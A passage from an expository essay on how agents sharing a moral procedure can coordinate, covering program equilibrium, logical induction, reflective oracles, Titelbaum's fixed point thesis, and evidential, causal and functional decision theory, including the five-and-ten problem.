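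Even people who have studied these programs closely therefore can't tell what happens in some pairings. One program defects only if it can prove that its opponent is one specific program. When it meets a FairBot with the same budget, its search fails and it co-operates. To co-operate in return, the FairBot needs a short enough proof that this search fails, and whether there is one depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of consistency proofs. The FairBot's procedure is still well-defined, because a long enough computation would show whether it co-operates or defects.

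### Simulation that stops at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returns to running the other program, but prevents the regress with a random choice. His program co-operates outright with some small probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies the result. He compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that co-operates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

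Let *e* be 0.1, and suppose Whiff and Poof both submit this program. Whiff's program has a 10% chance of co-operating immediately and a 90% chance of calling a simulated copy of Poof's program, which has the same chances. The probability of needing more than *n* calls is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.5% when *n* is 50 and 0.003% when *n* is 100. This probability approaches 0 as *n* increases, so the process halts with probability 1, although there is no maximum number of calls.

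Let *m* be the average number of calls, counting the first. Then *m* = 1 + 0.9*m*, so *m* = 10. The last call co-operates outright, the call before it copies this, and so on back to the first. Whiff's and Poof's programs therefore both co-operate, however many calls they make.

The random choice can lower Whiff's payoff against other opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if Poof submits a program that always defects, Poof gets 4 a tenth of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.2. Whiff gets an average of 1.8, compared with the 2 he would get by always defecting. But Poof would get 3 by submitting Oesterheld's program, so Poof gains nothing by switching to constant defection.

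The method fails with three players if each program simulates both others. With *e* at 0.1, each call makes 1.8 further calls on average. The probability *h* that the process halts satisfies *h* = 0.1 + 0.9*h*², because both simulations have to halt. *h* is the smaller solution, 1/9, so the computation runs forever with probability 8/9.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program use a sequence of random numbers to decide at the start how many rounds deep its simulations will go. It gives the programs it simulates the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, which puts them at earlier rounds. A program in the first round simulates no other programs. If the programs don't store and reuse results, the expected running time is still infinite for small *e*, because they repeat the same simulations so many times. If they store the results, the expected running time is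 finite and grows only polynomially as *e* shrinks.

If all the programs share the same random numbers, they can achieve any payoffs that the players could jointly produce and that give each player strictly more than the others could hold him to. If each program has its own random numbers, they can't always do this. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. They get 10 each if they all co-operate, but a lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

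Suppose one pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. The other two programs may each detect this, but their simulations use different random numbers, so they often don't both detect it. They can't reliably hire lawyers at the same time, and the defector can expect more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no equilibrium of a broad class of simulation programs guarantees full co-operation here. Utilitarians don't need to deter one another, because they all want the best total result, but they still need simulations that end.

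Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how programs that use proofs can also co-operate with programs that use simulation. Suppose Whiff's program looks for a proof that Poof's is certain to co-operate, and Poof submits the program that stops at random. If Whiff's program co-operates, Poof's is certain to do so too, since it either co-operates outright or copies Whiff's. S can prove this. So if S proves that Whiff's program co-operates, S also proves that Poof's is certain to co-operate, and Whiff's program finds this proof and co-operates. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that Whiff's program co-operates, and both programs co-operate.

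### Access, robustness and cost

Comparing texts takes very little computation but requires access to the exact text, and small differences matter. FairBot can handle differences in wording, programming language and even, within limits, the formal system. However, it must be able to prove something about the other program's text, and Cooper and colleagues note that this may be impossible for a large neural network. Searching through every proof up to a given length also quickly becomes impractical. Simulation requires only the ability to run the other program on chosen inputs, not any understanding of it, and treats two programs that always act alike the same way. However, it fails if the other program never halts.

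According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), program analysis was so fragile in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a built-in way to simulate their opponents.

Regan's requirements for a co-operative procedure provide another comparison. The table considers the three programs with Whiff and Poof's buttons, where "push" replaces "co-operate".

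| Requirement | Comparing texts | Proofs of limited length | Random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent can follow it alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent can follow it whatever the other does | Yes | Yes | Only if the other program halts |
| Any number can follow it together | Yes, by comparing every text | Yes, by seeking a proof about everyone else | Only with a change for three or more |
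| It is not circular | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It takes finitely many steps | Yes | Yes | With probability 1 |
| Followers identify exactly the other followers | Only if they use identical texts | No | No |
| It is adaptable | No | No | No |

The text-matching program isn't adaptable because it holds back when a program with a different text always pushes, which yields 0 instead of 10. The proof-based program fails in the pairing worked out above. The randomly stopping program sometimes pushes when the other never does, which reduces the expected outcome from 6 to 5.4 when *e* is 0.1.

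A cleverer program couldn't be adaptable either if it always halts and doesn't use random numbers. Poof could submit a program that runs Whiff's program and does the opposite. The outcome would always be worth 0, and Whiff's other act would have been better given what Poof did. Regan's procedure P is adaptable because an agent satisfies it only if he is right about what others do. But Whiff couldn't satisfy P if Poof did the opposite of whatever Whiff did, whereas an always-halting program would still give him an answer.

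The programs show how agents could come to know the kind of thing P requires them to know. Regan leaves this open, whereas FairBot derives its belief about the other program from that program's source code, without first assuming that the other will co-operate.

But it deals only with one pair of acts that the programmer has already chosen, and has no step for finding the best plan for a group after somebody like Clod drops out. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. When there are several good outcomes, programs modelled on FairBot still need a way to choose which one to aim for.

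### People who cannot read one another's procedures

If Whiff and Poof are human, they have no program texts to exchange. Barasz and colleagues say their theorems have no direct implications for human beings, whose ability to read one another is only remotely like access to a program's text. Levine observes that people can partly read each other's intentions from tone of voice, body language and facial expressions, and that they use contracts, treaties and audits to make commitments credible. Someone could also write down the procedure she intends to follow and show it to everyone. Readers could then prove things about the document, but they would still have to trust her to follow it.

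Duclaux and colleagues model this partial access by giving each program only a set of probabilities about which program it faces. They prove that if each player can always change what his own program does without changing what the other program observes, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are the equilibria of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. In Regan's button case, Whiff and Poof would be left with the same outcomes that AU already allows.

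Co-operation can return when programs have more information about their opponents. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma, varying how much the signals revealed about the opponent and how confident a program had to be before it co-operated. When programs required 80% confidence, full co-operation became an equilibrium once signals based on behaviour removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 50% confidence, removing 14% was enough. When programs required certainty, full co-operation was an equilibrium only under complete transparency.

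These figures depend on the programs chosen and don't measure how well people need to know each other. But they suggest that demanding a proof is a poor policy for agents who can't inspect one another. Whiff usually won't have a text to search or a copy of Poof to run, so he has to decide whether to push based on how likely he thinks Poof is to push.

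## Assigning probabilities to an output that has not been computed

If Whiff has the text of the procedure that he and Poof both follow but hasn't worked through it, he needs an *output credence*, his probability that the procedure outputs "push". Standard probability theory allows this credence to be only 0 or 1.

### Certainty about every logical truth

Under the standard rules of probability, if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the procedure outputs "push". This follows from its text by calculation alone, so it is true in every logically possible situation, and every claim, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies it. Whiff must therefore be as sure that the procedure outputs "push" as he is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if the calculation would take him a year. If the procedure doesn't output "push", he must be equally sure that it doesn't. Only someone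 who already knew every logical truth could obey these rules, which is known as the problem of *logical omniscience*.

The usual argument for the rules runs into the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose Whiff's credence is 0.5 and he sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the procedure outputs "push". A bookmaker who has run the procedure and got "push" can buy the ticket and be certain of making 50 cents. He profits because he has done more arithmetic than Whiff, not because Whiff's opinions are muddled. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that only a logically omniscient person could avoid every such bet.

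The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of consistency for people who can't follow every implication. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule about implications only after the person has proved the implication. Whiff could then keep a credence of 0.5 until he finished the calculation, but he could equally well keep 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind don't determine what his credence should be before he has a proof.

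The logician Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that an agent's probabilities should cover only a limited stock of sentences and respect only the implications she can derive within it. Titelbaum points out in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that Gaifman's agent must still be certain of some logical truths. An earlier system by Daniel Garber allows doubt about many logical truths, but it also requires certainty about those that depend only on words like "and", "or" and "not".

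Titelbaum argues that nobody can remove the requirement completely without giving up the rules of consistency that make probabilities useful. Suppose an agent knows that Socrates is human, but is only 80% sure that if all humans are mortal, Socrates is mortal. She may then be 70% sure that all humans are mortal and only 50% sure that Socrates is. Similarly, she could be surer that a procedure outputs "push" in every case than that it does in this one.

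### Prices, traders and a limit on computation

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, keeps the bookmaker but limits his computing power. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens once a day.

1. A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proved sentences. One can picture mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database.
2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.
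3. *Traders* buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader's orders may depend on all the prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't make the orders jump. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to compute the strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
4. After each day's trading, we value a trader's holdings in every way that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit.

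The prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits them, and a sequence of prices that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

For example, suppose that a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, that a proof appears on day 10, and that a trader buys one share a day. After day 9 she has spent $4.50 and, as far as the published proofs show, might lose all of it. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth $1, so she gains 50 cents on each new one. Her profit grows without limit although she never risked more than $4.50, so these prices fail the criterion.

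Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If one sentence costs 20 cents a share and another costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 together. Once the deductive process proves that at least one of the two is true, the twenty shares are worth at least $10, even if it never proves either one individually.

Setting the prices is also circular, because it requires accounting for the traders' orders, which depend on the prices, but a solution always exists. Suppose there is one trader and one sentence. We raise a proposed price by the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or lower it by the number she would sell, stopping at $1 or $0. Her orders vary continuously with the price, so the adjusted price does too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the adjustment leaves some price unchanged. At that price she either doesn't trade, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so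 she can't profit. The argument also works for many sentences at once. A rule that outputs only "push" or "don't push" can lack a fixed point because it has no values in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines the efficient traders into one trader, adding more of them every day and giving each a budget and a small weight. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, so its total gain stays below $1. If any efficient trader could exploit these prices, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

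### What the credences come to reflect

Each price approaches a limit. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The limiting prices obey the ordinary rules of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute. This alone isn't very impressive, since a reasoner could get every theorem right in the limit by giving it a credence of 0 until its proof appeared.

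The more useful results concern credences before a proof is found. Suppose a numbered list of button cases is quick to write out, but running a moral procedure on case *n* takes far longer than *n* days. If the procedure outputs "push" in every case, a logical inductor's credence on day *n* that it outputs "push" in case *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly profit by buying an underpriced share, waiting for the proof, and reinvesting the money in another underpriced share. This holds even if there is no general proof that the procedure always outputs "push", as long as each case has its own proof.

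Suppose that the procedure outputs "push" in 70% of cases, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset of cases with a different frequency. The credence on day *n* then approaches 0.7. The same theorem supports the earlier estimate of one in ten for a distant digit of pi. If the axioms imply that the procedure outputs exactly one of the two acts in each case, the sum of the credences in "push" and "don't push" approaches 1, even while it is unclear which act the procedure outputs.

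If a procedure never finishes but the axioms can't prove this, a logical inductor never approaches certainty that there is no output. However, its credence on day *n* that the procedure finishes within *n*² steps approaches 0 as *n* grows, as does its credence for any other number of steps computable from *n*. So an agent could have good reason to stop waiting for an output without being able to prove that none will come.

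A logical inductor's credences about its own credences also become accurate. If its credence in a sentence on day *n* is well inside the range from 0.6 to 0.7, its credence on the same day that it is in that range approaches 1. Its current credence in a sentence also comes to match its forecast of its later credence, so it can't keep giving "push" a low credence while forecasting that further calculation will, on average, raise it.

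### No guarantee by any date

All these results describe what happens eventually. Someone could set every price on day 23 to 0, and the sequence would still meet the criterion, because one bad day offers traders only a limited profit. So meeting the criterion doesn't show that Whiff's credence today is good. The results about patterns also concern long lists of cases, and Whiff may face only one.

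He also cannot calculate in general how long he would have to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every level below 1, a date after which the theorem's price stays above that level. If there were such a function, we could determine whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a level that the price fails to exceed on some day after the date given for it. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem has a limit below 1. But no method can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem of a consistent theory that is strong enough to describe computations.

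The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, and it has no way to prioritize sentences. Someone choosing whether to push needs to concentrate on the sentences that affect that choice.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges another gap. How the algorithm updates its credences is not very transparent, so it doesn't show how a particular inference should change a particular credence. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the general approach from credences to choices. Its agent faces a long series of decisions, keeps testing efficiently computable hypotheses about what to do, and follows those whose forecasts of high rewards prove reliable. This is also a standard for long-run performance.

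### A sentence about its own credence

Credences about an output are harder to assign when the output depends on them. Consider the sentence "My credence in this sentence today is below 0.8", with a separate version for each day. Treat a logical inductor's credence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If today's credence is 0.7, the sentence is true, and a share that cost 70 cents pays $1. If the credence is 0.9, the sentence is false, and anyone who sold a share keeps the 90 cents. A trader could therefore make unlimited profits by buying whenever the price was clearly below 0.8, or by selling whenever it was clearly above, if either happened on infinitely many days. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its credences must approach 0.8.

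The credence can't be 0.8 every day. If it were, the sentence would be false, because 0.8 isn't below 0.8, and traders could profit by selling. A trader who bought whenever the price was below 0.8 and sold whenever it was 0.8 or more would profit at every possible price. The continuity requirement excludes this strategy. Permitted traders respond only gradually to changes in the price, so they can't reliably distinguish a price just below 0.8 from one just above it.

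The price is therefore slightly below 0.8 on some days and not on others. Someone who buys at almost 80 cents gains about 20 cents if the sentence is true and loses about 80 if it is false, so she breaks even if four-fifths of the versions are true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true versions keeps returning to about 80%, and that no efficient method can find a bias in the prices. Each version is still either true or false, and anyone can find out which by computing that day's price precisely enough.

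This gives an agent a reasonable credence even when her procedure seems to undermine any estimate. Suppose the procedure is "push if and only if your credence today that this procedure outputs 'push' is below 0.8". Neither 0 nor 1 is a correct credence, but one close to 0.8 can be well calibrated. The procedure still outputs a definite act each day, although the agent can't predict it with confidence.

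If we replace "below" with "above", high and low credences both confirm themselves. Traders would have nothing to correct in either case, so the criterion doesn't favour one over the other, even if one would have better consequences. Logical induction therefore doesn't answer Regan's original complaint about AU.

Self-reference also complicates how a logical inductor relies on its future credences. Take the sentence "My credence in this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.5". If tomorrow's credence is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so today's credence conditional on that should be close to 0. But conditional on tomorrow's credence being extremely close to 0.5, whether above or below, today's credence should be about 0.5.

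### Randomised answers

A logical inductor deals with self-reference by approaching a threshold over time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, instead study an idealised device, called an oracle, that gives consistent answers immediately. Programs can query the oracle about whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

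Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

- If 1 − *x* is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer yes, so *x* = 1. But then 1 − *x* is 0.
- If 1 − *x* is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer no, so *x* = 0. But then 1 − *x* is 1.
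- If 1 − *x* equals 1/2, then *x* is also 1/2, which the oracle's rules allow.

So the program outputs 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently, provided that the programs finish with probability 1. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a computer program can approximate such an oracle, with answers that eventually settle.

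Probabilities also give a solution to the pair of rules that earlier produced a cycle of length four. Let *a* be the probability that Whiff pushes and *b* the probability that Poof does. If Whiff's rule matches Poof's probability and Poof's rule reverses Whiff's, then

*a* = *b* and *b* = 1 − *a*.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *b* = 1 − *b*, so both probabilities are 1/2. This is the only solution. If both rules match, the equations are

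*a* = *b* and *b* = *a*.

Any number from 0 to 1 satisfies these, as long as it is the same for both agents, so there are now infinitely many fixed points instead of two.

The number of solutions depends on which question the programs ask the oracle. Suppose each matching program asks only whether the other is more than 50% likely to push, and pushes if the answer is yes. Then there are three solutions, in which both probabilities are 0, both are 1/2, or both are 1. Both probabilities could not be 0.7, because the oracle would then have to answer yes to both questions, and both programs would be certain to push. When one program matches and the other opposes, the only solution with this question is still 1/2 for each.

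But the acts still have no solution, even though the probabilities do. Suppose Whiff is supposed to match Poof, and Poof is supposed to do the opposite of Whiff. Poof fails if they do the same thing and Whiff fails if they don't, so one of them fails every time. Randomising only makes each of them fail half the time. A moral theory that required definite acts would have to be rewritten to require specific probabilities of acting, and its defenders would have to explain why meeting that requirement is good enough.

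These probabilities also differ in kind from Whiff's credence about a procedure he hasn't run. With a reflective oracle, the act itself may be random, in which case Whiff couldn't work out the result in advance, however long he thought about it.

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that choose whichever act has the higher expected utility, given how the other agents behave. When several of these agents interact, they always play a *Nash equilibrium*, possibly one in which they choose at random. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

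With Regan's buttons, this allows three consistent answers. If Poof pushes with probability *b*, Whiff can expect 10*b* from pushing and 6(1 − *b*) from not pushing. He should push if *b* is above 3/8 and not push if it is below. At exactly 3/8 the two acts are equally good, so he may randomise. The same is true of Poof. Both may therefore push, neither may push, or each may push with probability 3/8. The first two answers are worth 10 and 6, and the third is worth 3.75 on average. Allowing probabilities guarantees at least one consistent answer, but it doesn't select the best one, and here it adds one that is worse than the other two.

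### Is it irrational to be unsure?

All of this assumes that Whiff can reasonably doubt what his procedure outputs. Titelbaum defends a view that seems to rule this out, at least if the procedure determines what rationality requires. His *fixed point thesis* is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." More exactly, it is never rational to hold a false belief about what rationality requires if the truth can be known without relying on experience. What a fully specified procedure outputs for a fully specified case seems to be knowable in this way.

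Titelbaum derives the thesis from a principle that most philosophers accept, that it is irrational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose that rationality requires Whiff to intend to push, but permits him to believe that rationality forbids this intention. If he has that belief, he either lacks a required intention or has an intention that he believes rationality forbids. He is irrational in both cases, so rationality can't permit the belief.

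His other argument concerns rules that undermine themselves. Take the rule "believe what people tell you", and suppose somebody tells you that it is irrational to believe what people tell you. If you follow the rule, you end up with a belief that you believe to be irrational. We could add the exception "unless it contradicts this rule", but several rules together can still undermine one another. Suppose you see that you have hands, and somebody tells you that either you have no hands or it is irrational to believe what people tell you. This claim doesn't contradict the rule about testimony, but together with your rules about perception and logical inference, it leads to the same conclusion. Titelbaum concludes that each rule needs a broader exception, for anything that contradicts a truth about what rationality requires.

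One reply is that the thesis forbids false beliefs, while a person whose credence in "push" is 0.6 might have no belief either way. Titelbaum deliberately words the thesis so that it doesn't require anyone to have beliefs about every requirement. But he leaves open whether rationality also requires certainty about some truths about these requirements. If it does, a credence of 0.6 could be a mistake even without a false belief.

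A better reply is that rationality requires an attitude only when the reasons for it are sufficiently obvious or accessible to the person, a view compatible with Titelbaum's arguments. On this view, if the procedure would take Whiff a year to run, its output doesn't yet determine what it is rational for him to do, and he makes no rational mistake by being unsure. The thesis would still apply to an output he could find in a few steps, and it seems fair to criticise him for not bothering to find it.

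This limit on what rationality requires doesn't carry over to Regan's theory, in which the difficulty of running the procedure doesn't affect which act is right. But the thesis may not carry over either. Titelbaum isn't sure that it holds for standards that depend on facts beyond a person's reach. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of someone about to drink a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. On Williams's view, the person has a reason not to drink it, but no reason to believe that he shouldn't. A defender of CU can say much the same about Whiff. If Whiff wrongly concludes that the procedure outputs "don't push", he fails to do the right act, but it doesn't follow that he is irrational.

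Titelbaum thinks the strongest objection to the thesis comes from what it implies about disagreeing with experts. In the example, Greg solves an arithmetical problem correctly, and then a thousand better mathematicians tell him he has made a mistake. According to the thesis, he shouldn't come to share their view. Titelbaum admits that this feels preposterous, but he thinks the principle against believing one's own attitudes to be irrational is more fundamental than our intuitions about experts. He is willing to grant that their testimony weakens Greg's justification, as long as it never makes the false answer the rational one to believe.

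People ask how Greg could know that he was the one who reasoned correctly. Titelbaum answers that his rule applies to whoever reasoned correctly and doesn't have to identify that person. This is a reasonable defence of a standard for evaluating people, but it doesn't help someone who needs a credence about a procedure's output. If she has run a long procedure once and knows that she makes a mistake in about one run in ten, she has empirical evidence about her reliability. It would be strange to ignore that evidence just because the output is a matter of logic.

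Logical induction partly supports Titelbaum's claim that people can't abandon logical omniscience and keep their other standards of consistency. On day 17, a logical inductor might assign 0.12 to "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 to ψ, which breaks a basic rule of probability. Its credences become consistent only as they approach certainty about the theorems. But this doesn't show that Whiff should be certain today. Titelbaum says that he is evaluating states of mind, not telling people which ones to adopt, and that when every available state is flawed, a person has to choose between flaws. Even if Whiff's doubt is a flaw, he can't correct it by becoming certain, because he doesn't yet know which answer to be certain of.

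## Choosing an act while unsure what one's own procedure will output

Regan's co-operators have to be right about one another, and he doesn't say how they should act when they can't be. This suits his purpose of defining the right act. But Whiff still has to decide whether to push his button, and he needs a rule for acting on his credence about what his own procedure will output.

### A threshold for pushing

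Under the simplest rule, Whiff treats Poof's act as an uncertain fact that Whiff can't influence. Let *p* be the probability that Poof pushes. Pushing is then worth 10*p* on average and holding back is worth 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff should push if *p* is above 3/8, the same threshold as in the calculation with reflective oracles.

If Whiff has no idea what Poof will do and gives him an even chance of pushing, he should push, because he expects 5 from pushing and 3 from holding back. If both agents reason this way, they get 10. But if each has reason to put the other's chance of pushing below 0.375, both hold back and get 6, and each has acted sensibly given his own probability. So this version of AU can still leave both agents with the worse outcome.

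### Two ways to use a correlation

The calculation used the same *p* for both of Whiff's acts. This is questionable if Poof follows the same procedure as Whiff, because the output that determines Whiff's act then also affects what Poof does.

Suppose that they do share a procedure, that Poof sometimes makes mistakes in applying it, and that Whiff hasn't run it. Whiff thinks Poof is 80% likely to push if the procedure outputs "push" for Whiff, and 30% likely to push if it doesn't. His own output credence in "push" is only 0.1. The overall probability that Poof pushes is therefore

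(0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.35.

Whiff can use either the two separate probabilities or the overall one.

| | With a separate probability for each act | With the overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Push** | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 |
| **Hold back** | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 6 × 0.65 = 3.9 |

The first column follows *evidential decision theory*, on which an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value given that she does it. Whiff's pushing would be good evidence that Poof pushes, so Whiff should push. The second column follows *causal decision theory*, on which only the effects of an act count. Whiff's act has no effect on Poof's, so the probability that Poof pushes is 0.35 for both acts, and Whiff should hold back. The causal result depends on Whiff's output credence of 0.1, which might change once he notices which way he is leaning.

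Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents to argue against the causal method. Each gets 2 if both co-operate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the other agent co-operates with probability *p*, the causal method gives 2*p* for co-operating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting, so defecting always looks better. But the two agents are bound to act alike, so each actually gets 2 by co-operating and 1 by defecting. Co-operating still does better if the other agent does the same thing only 90% of the time, yielding 1.8 on average compared with 1.2 for defecting.

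They also give a case against the evidential method. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly learns whether there is a scandal. She then asks it for $100 million if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. Her message explains these conditions, so paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An evidential agent therefore pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that always pays loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that always refuses.

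So an agent does badly if she ignores every correlation her act doesn't cause, and also if she relies on all of them. Whiff's correlation seems useful, because it comes from a shared procedure.

### Supposing that a procedure outputs something else

To compare his two acts, Whiff has to consider both outputs, although his procedure has only one. We can imagine a world much like ours in which Whiff was ill, and ask what would have happened. But there is no possible world in which the same procedure, applied correctly to the same case, outputs something different, just as there is none in which 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*.

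Before running the procedure, Whiff can avoid the difficulty by using ordinary conditional probabilities. The probability that Poof pushes, given that the procedure outputs "push", is the probability of both (0.08) divided by the probability of that output (0.1). If Whiff then learns that the procedure outputs "don't push", both numbers become 0. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent who knows her own act has to divide 0 by 0 to evaluate the alternatives this way.

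Logical implication gives too many answers rather than none, since everything follows from a contradiction. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that mathematicians seem to reason this way in proofs by contradiction. They suppose that there is a largest prime and accept whatever follows, however absurd. By this standard, if Whiff's procedure output "push", the outcome would be worth both 10 and 0.

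Schwarz adds that credences revised on an impossible supposition probably don't obey the rules of probability, because the agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. When Whiff supposes that his procedure outputs "push" here, it is also unclear whether its outputs in other cases stay the same. If they don't, he might choose to push because of the benefits of doing something else in a different case.

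One might count only what follows from the supposition by a short proof, before the contradiction appears. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* tests this idea on an agent choosing between two acts, one that pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and another that pays 5. The example is meant to show that a short proof can connect an act to a result that intuitively wouldn't have followed from it.

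Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a theory that relies on counterpossibles, and acknowledge that its main drawback is the lack of a satisfactory account of them. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to work out only how other people's acts or predictions would differ if her procedure had a different output, which doesn't require a theory of all impossible suppositions.

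The comparison with mathematicians works while Whiff doesn't know the output, because he is then in the same position as someone with an unproved conjecture. It is less helpful once he knows the output.

Schwarz suggests supposing instead, "I am the kind of agent who pushes in this situation", which is possible because such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, that an agent imagine using a different procedure from her own. They object that she would still have to imagine that people who predict her actual procedure respond as if it had changed. Similarly, if Whiff supposes that he is a pusher, he can't infer anything about Poof until he decides whether Poof's act changes as well.

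### The five-and-ten problem

*5-and-10* informally describes how an agent who cares only about money might go wrong when choosing between $5 and $10. She supposes that she takes the $5, remembers that she always takes the larger sum, concludes that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5.

An agent choosing between $5 and $10 can take the $5 without making any error in logic. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that knows its own text and searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let M be the sentence "If the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

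1. Suppose that M has a proof.
2. The program finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of M is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" sentence with a false first part is true.
5. So if M has a proof, M is true. The program's formal system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves M.

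If the program searches long enough, it finds the proof of M and takes the $5. M is true, but only because the program acts on the proof, so further checking won't reveal a mistake.

A program that tries short proofs first will take the $10 here, because there is a short proof that each act yields the sum on the note. But trying short proofs first doesn't always work. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) imagines adding a long calculation to the branch that pays $10. The proof that each act yields the sum on the note then gets longer because it has to include the calculation, while the misleading proof can leave it out and stays about the same length.

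cousin_it's main example separates the agent from whoever supplies the proofs. The agent accepts any valid proof that one act is best, and the supplier searches only for a proof in favour of the worse act. By Löb's theorem, there is one. So checking every step of an argument isn't enough to protect an agent from someone who chooses which valid arguments to show her.

The problem also arises when the agent relies on probabilities. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, imagines an agent who chooses between $5 and $10 using a logical inductor, where one trader has most of the money in the inductor's market. The trader bets that the agent will get very little if she takes the $10, and the bet is void if she doesn't take it. The resulting prices make the $10 look bad, so she takes the $5. The trader therefore loses nothing and can make the same bet in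 the next round.

### Repairs and their faults

A real agent can't be completely sure what she will do, so she at least avoids dividing by 0 when she conditions on an act. But this uncertainty may be of the wrong kind. *Embedded Agency* describes a robot that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on turning right, the robot is broken and bad things are likely to follow, so it always turns left, even if the right-hand path is better.

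A more promising repair is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally picks an act at random and observes the result. Garrabrant shows that his agent then learns to take the $10 almost always. Some random acts could be disastrous, though, and an act can have different results when done at random than when done routinely. In one of his examples, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate her. Her random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so they have good results, and she learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect this and defects too.

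Whiff would have the same trouble. If Poof's act depends on what the procedure outputs but not on Whiff's random departures from it, Whiff would learn from those departures how often Poof pushes overall (0.35) but would never observe the 0.8.

Another repair, the *chicken rule*, requires an agent to do an act immediately if she proves that she won't do it. If her formal system is consistent, it then can't prove in advance that she won't take the $10, which blocks the misleading proof.

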